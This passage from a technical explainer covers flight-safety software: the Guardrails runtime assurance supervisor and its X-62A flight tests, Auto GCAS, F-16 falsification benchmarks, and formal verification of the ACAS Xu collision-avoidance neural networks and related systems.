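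$$100 \times 2 + \frac{100^2}{2 \times 32.2} \approx 200 + 155 = 355\ \text{ft}.$$

A supervisor that waits until $h$ reaches zero therefore lets the aircraft sink 355 ft below the floor. At twice the sink rate, the aircraft sinks about 1,020 ft below it, because the second term grows with the square of the sink rate. The right moment to act depends on the aircraft's whole state, including its pitch, bank and how hard it is already pulling, so no fixed buffer suits every case.

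### A safe set built from an escape manoeuvre

Guardrails determines when to intervene by simulating an escape. Its designers chose a backup manoeuvre, a fixed procedure that brings the aircraft back to safe flight. On the F-16 this is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, to the left or right depending on which is shorter. Holding altitude at a bank angle $\phi$ takes a load factor of $1/\cos\phi$, or 2 g at 60 degrees. The load factor is the force that presses the pilot into the seat, as a multiple of normal weight. The same manoeuvre enforces several limits, since levelling off keeps the aircraft between the altitude floor and ceiling, and turning back keeps it out of forbidden airspace ahead.

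The designers also need a backup set, a small set of states from which the backup manoeuvre keeps the aircraft safe forever. Since an aircraft cannot stop in flight, Hobbs and colleagues suggest safe circles in which it can loiter. Guardrails uses the states in which the 180-degree turn is complete. The example formula Singletary and colleagues give for this set tests only the heading. For the theorem below to apply, the set must also exclude states in which the aircraft is below the floor or will sink below it.

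From the present state $x$, the software now simulates the backup manoeuvre for $T$ seconds. Write $\varphi_b(\theta, x)$ for the predicted state after $\theta$ seconds, and let $h_b$ be a function that is at least zero exactly on the backup set. The result of the simulation is a single number:

$$h_I(x) = \min\Bigl\{\ \min_{0 \le \theta \le T} h\bigl(\varphi_b(\theta, x)\bigr),\ \ h_b\bigl(\varphi_b(T, x)\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

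The first part is the smallest clearance along the escape path, and the second tests whether the path ends in the backup set. If the manoeuvre loses 355 ft, as calculated above, and ends well inside the backup set, an aircraft 500 ft above the floor has $h_I = 500 - 355 = 145$ ft. When the aircraft is still 300 ft above the floor, the value is already −55 ft.

The states with $h_I \ge 0$ form the implicit safe set. Nobody has to write down its boundary, because the software only has to check whether the current state is in the set. Singletary and colleagues use a theorem showing that this set is control-invariant, meaning that some available control keeps the aircraft inside it for ever. If an aircraft in the set flies the backup manoeuvre for one second, the rest of the predicted path still clears the floor and ends in the backup set, where the aircraft can remain safely. The new state is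 therefore also in the implicit safe set, and so is every later one.

Guardrails simulates one path from the aircraft's current state and repeats this as the aircraft moves. This takes far less computation than checking a grid of states. The aircraft model has eight state variables, and a grid with only 50 values for each would have about 39 trillion points. A disadvantage is that the set of states counted as safe depends on the chosen manoeuvre. If the level turn would break the floor but a harder pull-up would not, the state counts as unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues also point out that a longer simulation allows a smaller backup set but makes the prediction more sensitive to noise and errors in the model.

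### Barrier functions and blending

Guardrails still needs a rule for combining the pilot's commands with the backup manoeuvre. The usual rule comes from the theory of control barrier functions. Such a function $b$ is at least zero on the safe states, and some available command can always stop it from falling too fast. In the simplest case the requirement is

$$\dot b \ge -k\,b$$

for a positive constant $k$, where $\dot b$ is the rate at which $b$ changes. If $b$ is the clearance and $k$ is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 500 ft above the floor may sink at up to 50 ft/s, but at 100 ft it may sink at only 10 ft/s. The clearance then shrinks no faster than $e^{-kt}$ and never reaches zero. A typical supervisor solves a small optimisation problem many times a second to find the command closest to the pilot's that meets this requirement.

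For an aircraft, clearance is an awkward choice of barrier function because the pilot's command does not affect the sink rate immediately. In the Guardrails model, the command changes the load factor after a lag, the load factor changes the pitch, and the pitch changes the rate of climb. The commanded load factor therefore first appears in the third derivative of the altitude. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, handle such delays with a condition on several derivatives together:

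$$b^{(r)} + k_{r-1}b^{(r-1)} + \dots + k_1\dot b + k_0 b \ge 0,$$

where $r$ is the number of times one must differentiate $b$ before the command appears. They adjust the aggressiveness of their supervisor to the pitch, bank and airspeed. In simulation, it kept an F-16 from hitting the ground in 849 of 850 random dives.

A condition of this kind protects the aircraft only if a command within the aircraft's physical limits can satisfy it. The implicit safe set meets this requirement because the backup manoeuvre provides a sequence of feasible commands from every state in the set. But the usual optimisation would then need the derivatives of $h_I$, which describe how the simulation's result changes with each state variable. These take a lot of computation for a model as large as an aircraft's.

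Guardrails does without the derivatives and takes a weighted average instead:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max\{0,\,h_I\}}.$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how close the aircraft gets to the boundary before the backup manoeuvre gains much weight. With an illustrative $\beta$ of 0.01 per foot, suppose the pilot commands 0.5 g and the backup manoeuvre calls for 2 g. At $h_I = 145$ ft, the weight $\lambda$ is 0.23 and the aircraft receives a command of about 0.85 g. At $h_I = 50$ ft, $\lambda$ is 0.61 and the command is 1.41 g. At $h_I = 0$, the command is exactly the backup's 2 g.

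A second theorem states that the aircraft never leaves the implicit safe set under this blended control. To leave, it would have to cross the set's boundary, where $h_I = 0$. At the boundary, $\lambda = 1$, so the backup manoeuvre has full control and, by the first theorem, keeps the aircraft in the set. The proof requires the commands to vary smoothly enough with the state to rule out a sudden jump near the boundary.

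Other supervisors switch between the two controllers. Hobbs and colleagues note that these supervisors can switch back and forth near the boundary, which wears out the actuators and feels abrupt to people on board. Designers can prevent this by latching the switch, so that the backup controller stays in control until a separate release condition holds. Blending avoids the switch and leaves the pilot some influence up to the boundary.

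### Fourteen test points

The test aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, which the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California uses to test flight software. The team made five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024 and completed 14 test points (planned test conditions). These covered limits on load factor and altitude, a geofence (a vertical boundary that the aircraft must not cross) and combinations of them. The pilot was told to try to break the limits.

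For the altitude test, the team set a floor of 18,700 ft and a ceiling of 22,700 ft. The floor is higher than any mountain in the contiguous United States, so dropping through it would not have endangered the aircraft. The pilot started just below 21,000 ft, tried to climb through the ceiling for a while, and then tried to descend through the floor. The aircraft stayed between the two limits. The weight $\lambda$ never reached 1, so the pilot always had partial control. When the pilot steered away from a limit, $\lambda$ fell quickly.

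Near the floor, the aircraft bobbed for part of a 50-second stretch while the pilot pushed against the limit. $\lambda$ fell as the aircraft rose, so the pilot's input regained influence and the aircraft sank until the backup manoeuvre lifted it again. The team could have damped the bobbing by taking more control away from the pilot near the floor, but prioritized the pilot's authority. Guardrails also began to intervene relatively far above the floor.

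In another test, the load factor had to stay between 0.2 and 4 g while the pilot pulled hard on the stick. Guardrails limited the command to this range without using an invariant set. This would be enough if the aircraft responded exactly as the model predicts, but the real aircraft overshot the limits by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points and describe these violations as minor. Strictly, "the load factor is always at most 4 g" was false of these traces, and its robustness value was slightly negative. A margin below 4 g or a more accurate model of the actuators could prevent the overshoot.

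The hardest tests combined all three kinds of limit. In one, the pilot flew towards the geofence while descending to the floor. Guardrails gradually banked the jet to 75 degrees, turned it parallel to the fence and blocked the pilot's attempts to bank back. Level flight at that angle takes 3.9 g, which is barely within the limit. The pilot then turned away, flew at the fence from the other direction with the nose down, reached the floor and pulled hard. Guardrails allowed the climb but capped the commanded load at 4 g. In a separate test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits for ten minutes, and the aircraft crossed neither the fence nor the floor.

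### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers a simplified aircraft, a point mass that always flies exactly where its nose points. Its roll rate and load factor follow commands with a simple lag. The only accelerations come from gravity and the load factor, and there is no wind. The theorem also assumes the software has exact state data, but real altimeters and navigation systems have errors.

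Such simplifications can use up a real safety margin. The recovery in the earlier calculation lasts about five seconds, so a 20 ft/s downdraught starting with it would add roughly 100 ft to the altitude loss. An aircraft that starts 400 ft above the floor would then drop below it, although the model classifies that starting state as safe. Singletary and colleagues argue that existing theory for simplified models can extend practical safety assurances to the full aircraft, but they do not report how large a margin that would require for the F-16. The flights are good evidence that the model was accurate enough for the altitude limits under the tested conditions, but they do not show how it would perform in stronger wind or with a faulty sensor.

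The equations that Guardrails controls also omit airspeed. The jet lost speed rapidly in some tests, and Singletary and colleagues suggest limiting pitch and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) to prevent this. Losing speed can also compromise the altitude floor, because a jet that is too slow cannot pull the load factor that the backup manoeuvre needs.

Guardrails is meant to supervise AI pilots as well, but a human flew all of these tests. El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* reports that the same aircraft completed 27 intercepts under AI control in April 2026, in separate tests. The theorem applies to any commands that vary smoothly enough with the state, so mathematically it makes little difference whether a human or an AI is flying. It might matter in practice, because a test pilot can try only a few ways of breaking a limit in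 five flights, and a neural network may issue patterns of commands, such as very rapid reversals, for which the simple lag model is less accurate.

### Searching for crashes in simulation

Engineers can also look for failures before flight. *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues, 2018) presents a simulated F-16 for this purpose, with 16 state variables and aerodynamics from wind-tunnel data. After a short delay, the simulated aircraft's recovery logic rolls the wings level and pulls 5 g until the nose is above the horizon. The code is unrelated to the software on real F-16s.

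The yearly falsification competition uses a version of this model with the formula

$$\square_{[0,15]}\ (\text{altitude} > 0),$$

which requires the aircraft to stay above the ground for 15 seconds. The tools may vary only the starting attitude, within a bank of 36 to 51 degrees, a nose-down pitch of 63 to 72 degrees and a 45-degree range of headings. In the results that Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, give for this model, four search methods found a crash in all ten of their trials, after an average of between 46 and 389 simulations. One tool in the competition had a hint from its developers to look for a large bank and a steep dive.

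A fifth method, Part-X, found no crash in any of its ten trials. Part-X also estimates what share of the possible starts leads to a violation, and both 95% confidence bounds for this share were zero. If the other methods' crashes are genuine, that estimate was wrong, and an engineer who had used only Part-X would have had a false assurance of safety. The competition's validation software does not yet support the F-16 model, so it has not confirmed the crashes.

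A crash in simulation does not always reveal a fault in the recovery logic, because recovery may have been impossible from the starting state. In *BEACON*, Yancosek and Baheri (2024) tested the same formula with starting altitudes from 900 to 4,000 ft and the nose pointing straight down or slightly past vertical. Their search method combines a statistical model of the robustness value with an evolutionary algorithm. Between 84% and 90% of its simulations ended in a crash, compared with 77% to 81% for the statistical method alone and 54% for the evolutionary algorithm alone.

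Many of these crashes were unavoidable. An aircraft that dives vertically at constant speed $v$ and pulls $n$ g needs a height of at least $v^2/(ng)$ to level off. At 540 ft/s, within the range of starting speeds, this is about 1,800 ft with a 5 g pull and 1,000 ft with 9 g, the highest load the benchmark permits. No recovery logic could therefore save an aircraft in such a dive at 900 ft. The figures compare search methods fairly, but they do not measure how often the recovery system fails.

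The results would be more useful for design if they separated starting states from which no controller could recover from those where a better controller could. Heidlauf and colleagues propose computing the boundary between states from which the recovery succeeds and states from which it fails, and using it in flight to decide when to start the manoeuvre. Guardrails tests the present state instead of computing the whole boundary. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) describes a program that alternates between finding starting conditions that make a simulated F-16 crash and adjusting a neural controller to avoid those crashes.

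### Auto GCAS and needless interruptions

F-16s in service have carried a supervisor of this kind since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses satellite navigation and a digital terrain map to predict the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery started now. When that path would come within a buffer distance of the terrain, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls 5 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as a latched switch because it keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

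In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds, an average of more than 900 ft/s. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over and brought the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 ft above the ground. By the formula used earlier, levelling off from 900 ft/s takes more than 3,100 ft even if the aircraft accelerates upwards at a net 4 g from the first instant. A warning could not have helped, because the pilot was unconscious.

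The US Air Force's research laboratory, AFRL, reports that ground collisions have accounted for about half of all F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths. It credited the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots by July 2020. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* quotes a Lockheed Martin executive who puts the total at no fewer than 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both counts come from organisations that developed the system, and they leave out needless activations and crashes it failed to prevent. Taiwan plans to install the system on all its F-16Vs by the end of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin installing it on two types of jet.

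The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. With a faulty navigation system, the software could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so it does not act when a supporting system has failed. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly or at too high an angle of attack. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose smaller buffers for low flying or turn the system off. In all these situations, the system enforces the altitude requirement less strictly or not at all.

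During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single needless automatic recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off, much as staff at Guam had inhibited their ground-based warnings. A 1995 study tested what pilots would accept by having them fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers decided that an activation is not a nuisance if it comes within the 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still avoid the ground. In the example of the aircraft sinking at 100 ft/s, Auto GCAS would have to start its recovery between 505 and 355 ft above the terrain, ignoring any buffer.

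Altunkaya and Özkol define a nuisance-free recovery even more strictly, as one that uses the strongest permitted command and brings the aircraft exactly to the edge of the buffer. Guardrails instead starts early and takes control gradually. With the illustrative value of $\beta$ used above, the backup manoeuvre would already supply 22% of the command at 505 ft. This makes the intervention gentler but restricts the pilot where Auto GCAS would not yet act. Singletary and colleagues want to reduce this early intervention by improving the backup manoeuvre or tuning $\lambda$.

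## The neural networks of ACAS Xu

When air traffic control fails to keep two aircraft apart, an onboard collision avoidance system is the last safeguard. It tracks nearby aircraft and, in the final minute before a possible collision, issues an instruction called an advisory, such as "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more". The system is meant to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other.

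Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Its designers wrote the logic by hand as a long list of if-then rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that a small change to these rules can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. For TCAS's successor, ACAS X, engineers specify what they want to avoid, and a computer works out the best advisory for each situation. ACAS Xu is the version for drones. Many drones climb too slowly to rely on vertical advisories alone, so ACAS Xu also advises turns.

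### From a table to 45 networks

The computation treats an encounter as a sequence of one-second steps. In each step, the system picks an advisory and the two aircraft move to a new state with known probabilities. NMACs carry a large penalty, and alerts and reversals carry smaller ones. The computer scores every advisory in every state and stores the scores in a table. The table for ACAS Xu's turn advisories takes over 2 GB, which is too much for certified aircraft computers.

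A neural network can approximate the table in far less memory. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied a set of 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network has five inputs:

- the distance $\rho$ to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the angle $\theta$ to the intruder, measured from the direction in which the drone (the "ownship") is flying
- the intruder's heading $\psi$ relative to the ownship's
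- the speeds $v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$ of the two aircraft.

The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs. That network's five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (COC), a weak left or right turn at 1.5° per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3° per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

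Each network has a total of 300 neurons in six layers between its inputs and outputs. Each neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise.

These networks are research prototypes trained on an early version of the table. They are not the certified ACAS Xu, so results about them do not apply to it.

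### Three of the ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten input-output properties for the networks, which have since become a standard test for verification tools. Distances below are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians, and an input that a property does not mention can take any value in the network's range. Property 1 is

$$\rho \ge 55{,}947.691,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 1145,\quad v_{\text{int}} \le 60 \quad\Rightarrow\quad y_{\text{COC}} \le 1500,$$

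where $y_{\text{COC}}$ is the score for COC. The intruder is more than nine nautical miles away and almost stationary compared with the ownship, so "clear of conflict" should not get a bad score.

Property 2 covers the same inputs, with a distant intruder, and requires that $y_{\text{COC}}$ is not the highest of the five scores, so COC must never be the worst advisory.

Property 3 concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the ownship:

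$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad |\theta| \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960$$

must imply that $y_{\text{COC}}$ is not the lowest score. The network must therefore advise a turn of some kind, but any of the four will do.

Katz and colleagues proved property 1 for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. Property 3 held for all 42 networks they tested. Property 2 failed for 35 of 36. They had expected it to hold, but after seeing the counterexamples they decided that the networks did not need to satisfy it. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may score COC worst even when the intruder is far away.

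### Checking a property by cases

For these properties, a counterexample is an input in the stated region whose output breaks the condition. A solver has to find one or show that none exists.

The ReLUs make this difficult. Each is either active and outputs its sum, or inactive and outputs zero. If the active neurons were known, the whole network would reduce to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, could complete the check. But 300 neurons have $2^{300}$ combinations of states, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

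A network with two neurons is small enough to check by hand. Let its input $x$ lie between −1 and 1, and let

$$a = \max(0, x),\qquad b = \max(0, -x),\qquad y = a + b.$$

One could think of $x$ as the scaled angle to an intruder and $y$ as the score for a turn, which is lowest when the intruder is straight ahead. Suppose the property is $y \le 1.5$. There are four cases:

- If $a$ is active and $b$ inactive, then $y = x$, which is at most 1.
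- If $b$ is active and $a$ inactive, then $y = -x$, which is also at most 1.
- If both are active, $x$ must be zero, and so is $y$.
- If both are inactive, $x$ and $y$ are again zero.

No case allows a score above 1.5, so the property holds.

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, avoids most of these cases by postponing them. It treats the sum entering a neuron and the value leaving it as separate variables, which may temporarily disagree. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with the same two-neuron network, asking whether some $x$ between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero and raises the output to 0.5. Because the output is the sum of $a$ and $b$, Reluplex then raises $a$ to 0.5. The sum entering that neuron must also be 0.5, which requires $x = 0.5$ and makes the sum entering the other neuron −0.5. All the variables now agree,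 so Reluplex has found an answer without considering any cases.

Reluplex split a neuron into its active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. Each split also narrowed the possible values of other neurons, and Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the neurons often settled the rest. Even so, property 1 took an average of 2.7 hours for each network on which the solver finished. Reluplex also used ordinary rounded computer arithmetic, so a result of "holds" was not strictly a proof. Katz and colleagues added checks to keep the rounding error small but did not claim to have eliminated the problem.

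### Bounds instead of cases

Most leading tools now begin with bound propagation, which carries a range of values through the network layer by layer. In the small network, $x$ lies between −1 and 1, so $a$ and $b$ each lie between 0 and 1 and $y$ lies between 0 and 2. The bound on $y$ is correct but too loose to prove $y \le 1.5$, because it is computed as if $a$ and $b$ could both be large, which they cannot.

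One remedy is to split the input range in half. For $x$ between 0 and 1, $b$ is zero and $y$ is at most 1. The same holds for the other half with $a$ and $b$ exchanged, so the property is true on both halves. In this method, called branch and bound, the tool computes a bound, stops if the bound proves the property, and otherwise splits the region and repeats this on each part. It can split the range of an input or, as Reluplex does, the state of a neuron.

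Better bounds reduce the number of splits. Between −1 and 1, the graph of $a$ never rises above the straight line from 0 to 1, and the graph of $b$ never rises above the line from 1 to 0. Therefore

$$y \le \frac{1+x}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} = 1.$$

The two $x$ terms cancel, so the property is proved without a split. In a network with 300 neurons, the lines leave gaps that add up from layer to layer, so some splitting is still necessary. A graphics processor can bound many of the parts at once.

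### The 2026 competition

The ten properties are one of the benchmarks in a yearly contest, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Properties 1 to 4 apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 instances. A tool has 116 seconds to check each instance, whereas in the original experiments some checks took days and others never finished.

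All 13 tools entered the ACAS Xu benchmark, which is a small part of the regular track. The track has 3,373 instances and includes much larger networks, many of them for images. The following five tools solved the most instances across the whole track.

| Tool | Proved | Counterexample found | Total solved | Wrong or missing counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
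| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 | 0 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. Vibecheck came a close second, although its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no tool finds the violation. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to supply a proof that others can check.

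In 2026 they also changed what counts as a valid counterexample. Earlier contests accepted one that missed the specification by a small tolerance, to allow for rounding. Suppose a network satisfies property 1 everywhere in the stated region but violates the output condition just outside that region, at a distance of 55,947.690 ft. One tool could correctly prove the property while another submitted this point as a counterexample, and because of the tolerance both answers could count as right.

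The input must now lie exactly within the stated region. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software and check, also without tolerance, whether the output meets the condition for a violation. If the output misses that condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that supplied the input still gets its points, because two programs can round the same calculation differently. But such a near miss no longer counts as evidence against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since the reference software also rounds.

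### How likely is a violation?

A single counterexample makes a property false, however rarely that input occurs. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead compute bounds on the probability of a violation when the inputs follow a given distribution.

Their program samples inputs to estimate where the property starts to fail, then cuts the input region into boxes along that boundary. Bound propagation shows that some boxes are entirely safe and others entirely unsafe, and leaves the rest undecided. In the two-neuron network, suppose every $x$ between −1 and 1 is equally likely and the property is $y \le 0.8$. If the program has shown that every $x$ with $|x| \le 0.75$ is safe and every $x$ with $|x| > 0.85$ is unsafe, the probability of a violation is between 15% and 25%. The true value is 20%, and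 smaller boxes would narrow the range around it.

Li and colleagues applied this to property 2 on nine ACAS Xu networks, with inputs that follow a bell curve. For one network, the probability of a violation was between 2.8% and 7.7%. For another it was between 0 and 1.5%, so that network might never violate the property. Their method took between 47 seconds and about 6.5 minutes per network, and gave narrower ranges than an earlier tool on all nine.

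These percentages depend on the assumed distribution of inputs, which need not resemble real traffic, so they are not accident rates. Li and colleagues also describe property 2 as forbidding COC to be the best advisory, whereas the 2017 version forbids it to be the worst, so comparing their figures with the 2017 results is risky.

### All ten properties can hold while aircraft collide

When two aircraft have already lost vertical separation and the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, none of the ten properties forbids the network from advising COC until the distance has fallen to 1,800 ft and only then advising a strong turn.

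At the speeds in property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 ft/s or more, so at 1,800 ft they are less than a second apart. A strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 ft sideways in that time. Even at the most favourable angles that property 3 allows, the two aircraft pass within 200 ft of each other. Every state that property 3 covers is therefore doomed once vertical separation is gone, like the state of the car that can no longer stop before the wall. The system updates its advisory about once a second, so an intruder can cross the whole band from 1,800 to 1,500 ft between two updates without the network receiving an input to which the property applies.

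Property 5 has a similar weakness. It requires a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left, but it covers only distances from 250 to 400 ft, which are already less than the 500 ft in the definition of an NMAC.

Julian and Kochenderfer, who both helped to write the Reluplex paper, call the properties "only sanity checks" in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). More properties of the same kind would cover more of the input space, but would not by themselves show that a near mid-air collision (NMAC) never happens, because that is a property of the closed loop of network and aircraft.

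### Following both aircraft through time

Julian and Kochenderfer did this for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, two simplified systems they modelled on early versions of ACAS X. These systems are separate from the 45 networks above.

VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents. Its state consists of the intruder's relative altitude, the ownship's vertical speed, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The method divides the possible states into 653,600 small cells and then proceeds as follows:

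1. For each cell, a bound propagation tool called ReluVal determines which advisories the network could issue anywhere in it. This took 52.5 million queries and 5.5 hours of processor time.
2. The program marks all cells in which an encounter can begin.
3. For every marked cell and every advisory possible there, it computes where the aircraft could be one second later and marks all the cells that this range touches.
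4. It repeats the last step until it marks a cell that contains an NMAC or until the set of marked cells stops changing.

If the set stops changing without an NMAC, none can happen at any later time either.

Suppose in one cell the intruder is 200 to 210 ft above, the ownship's vertical speed is between −1 and 1 ft/s, and the network always advises a descent. If the pilot accelerates downwards at exactly 12.2 ft/s², the intruder is between 205.1 and 217.1 ft above after one second. If the acceleration can be anything from 7.2 to 17.2 ft/s², the range widens to between 202.6 and 219.6 ft. The program marks the whole of every cell this range touches, including parts no aircraft could reach, so it can raise false alarms.

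With the pilot's acceleration fixed at its average value for each advisory, the aircraft were always at least 390 ft apart vertically when they lost horizontal separation. Julian and Kochenderfer then let the acceleration vary by up to $\delta$ in either direction. The guaranteed vertical separation fell to 101 ft at $\delta = 5$ ft/s² and to 12 ft at 6 ft/s², so the proof failed at 6 ft/s². The intruder flew level throughout, although the model used to design the advisories allowed it to accelerate vertically at up to $g/8$.

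The result at 5 ft/s² is also uncertain, because the program checks separation only once a second. An aircraft accelerating at 17 ft/s² can dip about 2 ft between checks, and the separation exceeds the limit by only 1 ft.

A pilot delay of up to three seconds caused a different failure, making NMACs reachable even at $\delta = 0$. If the intruder is slightly above, the network advises a descent, but the pilot may still be following an older advisory to climb. The ownship then passes above the intruder, the network reverses its advice, and the pilot again responds late. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that blocks a second reversal and could then prove the system safe despite the delay. Checking the ten properties could not have revealed this fault, because each property covers only one advisory at a time.

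### Turns are harder to prove

Verifying HorizontalCAS took 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that the system keeps the aircraft at least 1,046 ft apart if the intruder flies perfectly straight and the ownship turns at exactly the expected rates. When they relaxed these assumptions slightly, a near midair collision (NMAC) became reachable. They retrained the networks to alert more readily, and the proof then held for turn rates that differed from the assumed ones by up to 0.2° per second. The design model had let the intruder turn at up to 1° per second, five times as much.

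The proof also depended on the aircraft's relative speeds and the accuracy of the measured position. It assumed that the ownship flew at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s, and it failed when the speeds were equal. An intruder that is at least as fast and agile as the ownship can chase it into an NMAC, so no advisory system could guarantee safety against it. The proof also failed when the measured position could be wrong by 5% of the distance. In many cells the network could then advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, and the program had to allow for a pilot who alternates between the two until the aircraft meet.

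Any of these failed proofs may be a false alarm.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) analyses the ACAS Xu networks themselves. Its method encloses the aircraft's positions at every instant, so it cannot miss an unsafe state between two checks. It also considers only states reachable from the chosen starting points. In the scenario, both aircraft are at the same altitude, and the drone first detects the intruder from 8,000 ft away. The drone flies at 700 ft/s, and the intruder flies straight at 600 ft/s.

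After about 12 days of computation, Clavière and colleagues proved that no collision follows from 90.3% of the starting states. The share was only about 75% when the intruder came from ahead and to one side. They suggest using the map of unproved states in flight to switch to a more robust controller when an encounter starts in one of them.

No network could have reached 100%. If the two aircraft start heading straight at each other, they meet after about six seconds, and the first advisory takes effect after one second. Even if the drone turns strongly for the remaining time, it passes at about 480 ft, inside the 500 ft limit. A larger detection range or a sharper turn would help. For vertical advisories, researchers have also used deductive proof to work out which ones are safe, without analysing a network.

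### Safety nets

Another proposal is to keep the network and store corrections for its mistakes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, run a trained network on every point of the original table's grid and record the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the software first looks up the current state in this list and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The combination agrees with the original table at every grid point regardless of the network's accuracy, but a less accurate network needs a longer list.

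They built safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS:

| System | Grid points the network gets right | Networks | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| VerticalCAS | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both would fit into a modern flight management computer with 512 MB of memory. Christensen and colleagues compare the totals with the 4 GiB that a table for ACAS X needs, but these two systems are much smaller than ACAS X. HorizontalCAS has about 2.15 million grid points. An array that stores a one-byte advisory for each point would take about 2 MiB, less than half the size of the safety net. A similar array for VerticalCAS would take about 35 MiB. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VerticalCAS total to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the array. The case for safety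 nets therefore rests mainly on larger systems. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu has roughly 1.2 billion states for each network, compared with 53,792 in HorizontalCAS, and have not built a safety net on that scale.

The software rounds any state between grid points to the nearest one. The HorizontalCAS grid has 41 values for the angle to the intruder. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9° apart, and rounding can shift the angle by up to 4.5°. At a distance of 10,000 ft, a 4.5° shift moves the intruder's assumed position sideways by almost 800 ft. For an earlier safety net, another team proved agreement over whole boxes of states instead of single points, but only for fixed speeds and for aircraft that had already lost vertical separation.

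A safety net guarantees only that the software gives the same advice as the table. The table comes from a calculation that weighs the risk of a collision against the drawbacks of needless alerts, so following it exactly can still end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

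## Proving vertical collision advisories safe

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, examined the table itself while ACAS X was still in development. They studied the airliner version, which advises only climbs and descents. For each advisory, they worked out the states from which it is certain to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC). They could not prove that the table always prevents one, because two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to help.

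### The safe region of an advisory

The NMAC limits of 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically form a flat cylinder around the ownship. An intruder on a straight path either passes more than 500 ft to the side, where its altitude doesn't matter, or spends some time within 500 ft horizontally. An advisory is safe if it keeps the aircraft more than 100 ft apart vertically throughout that time.

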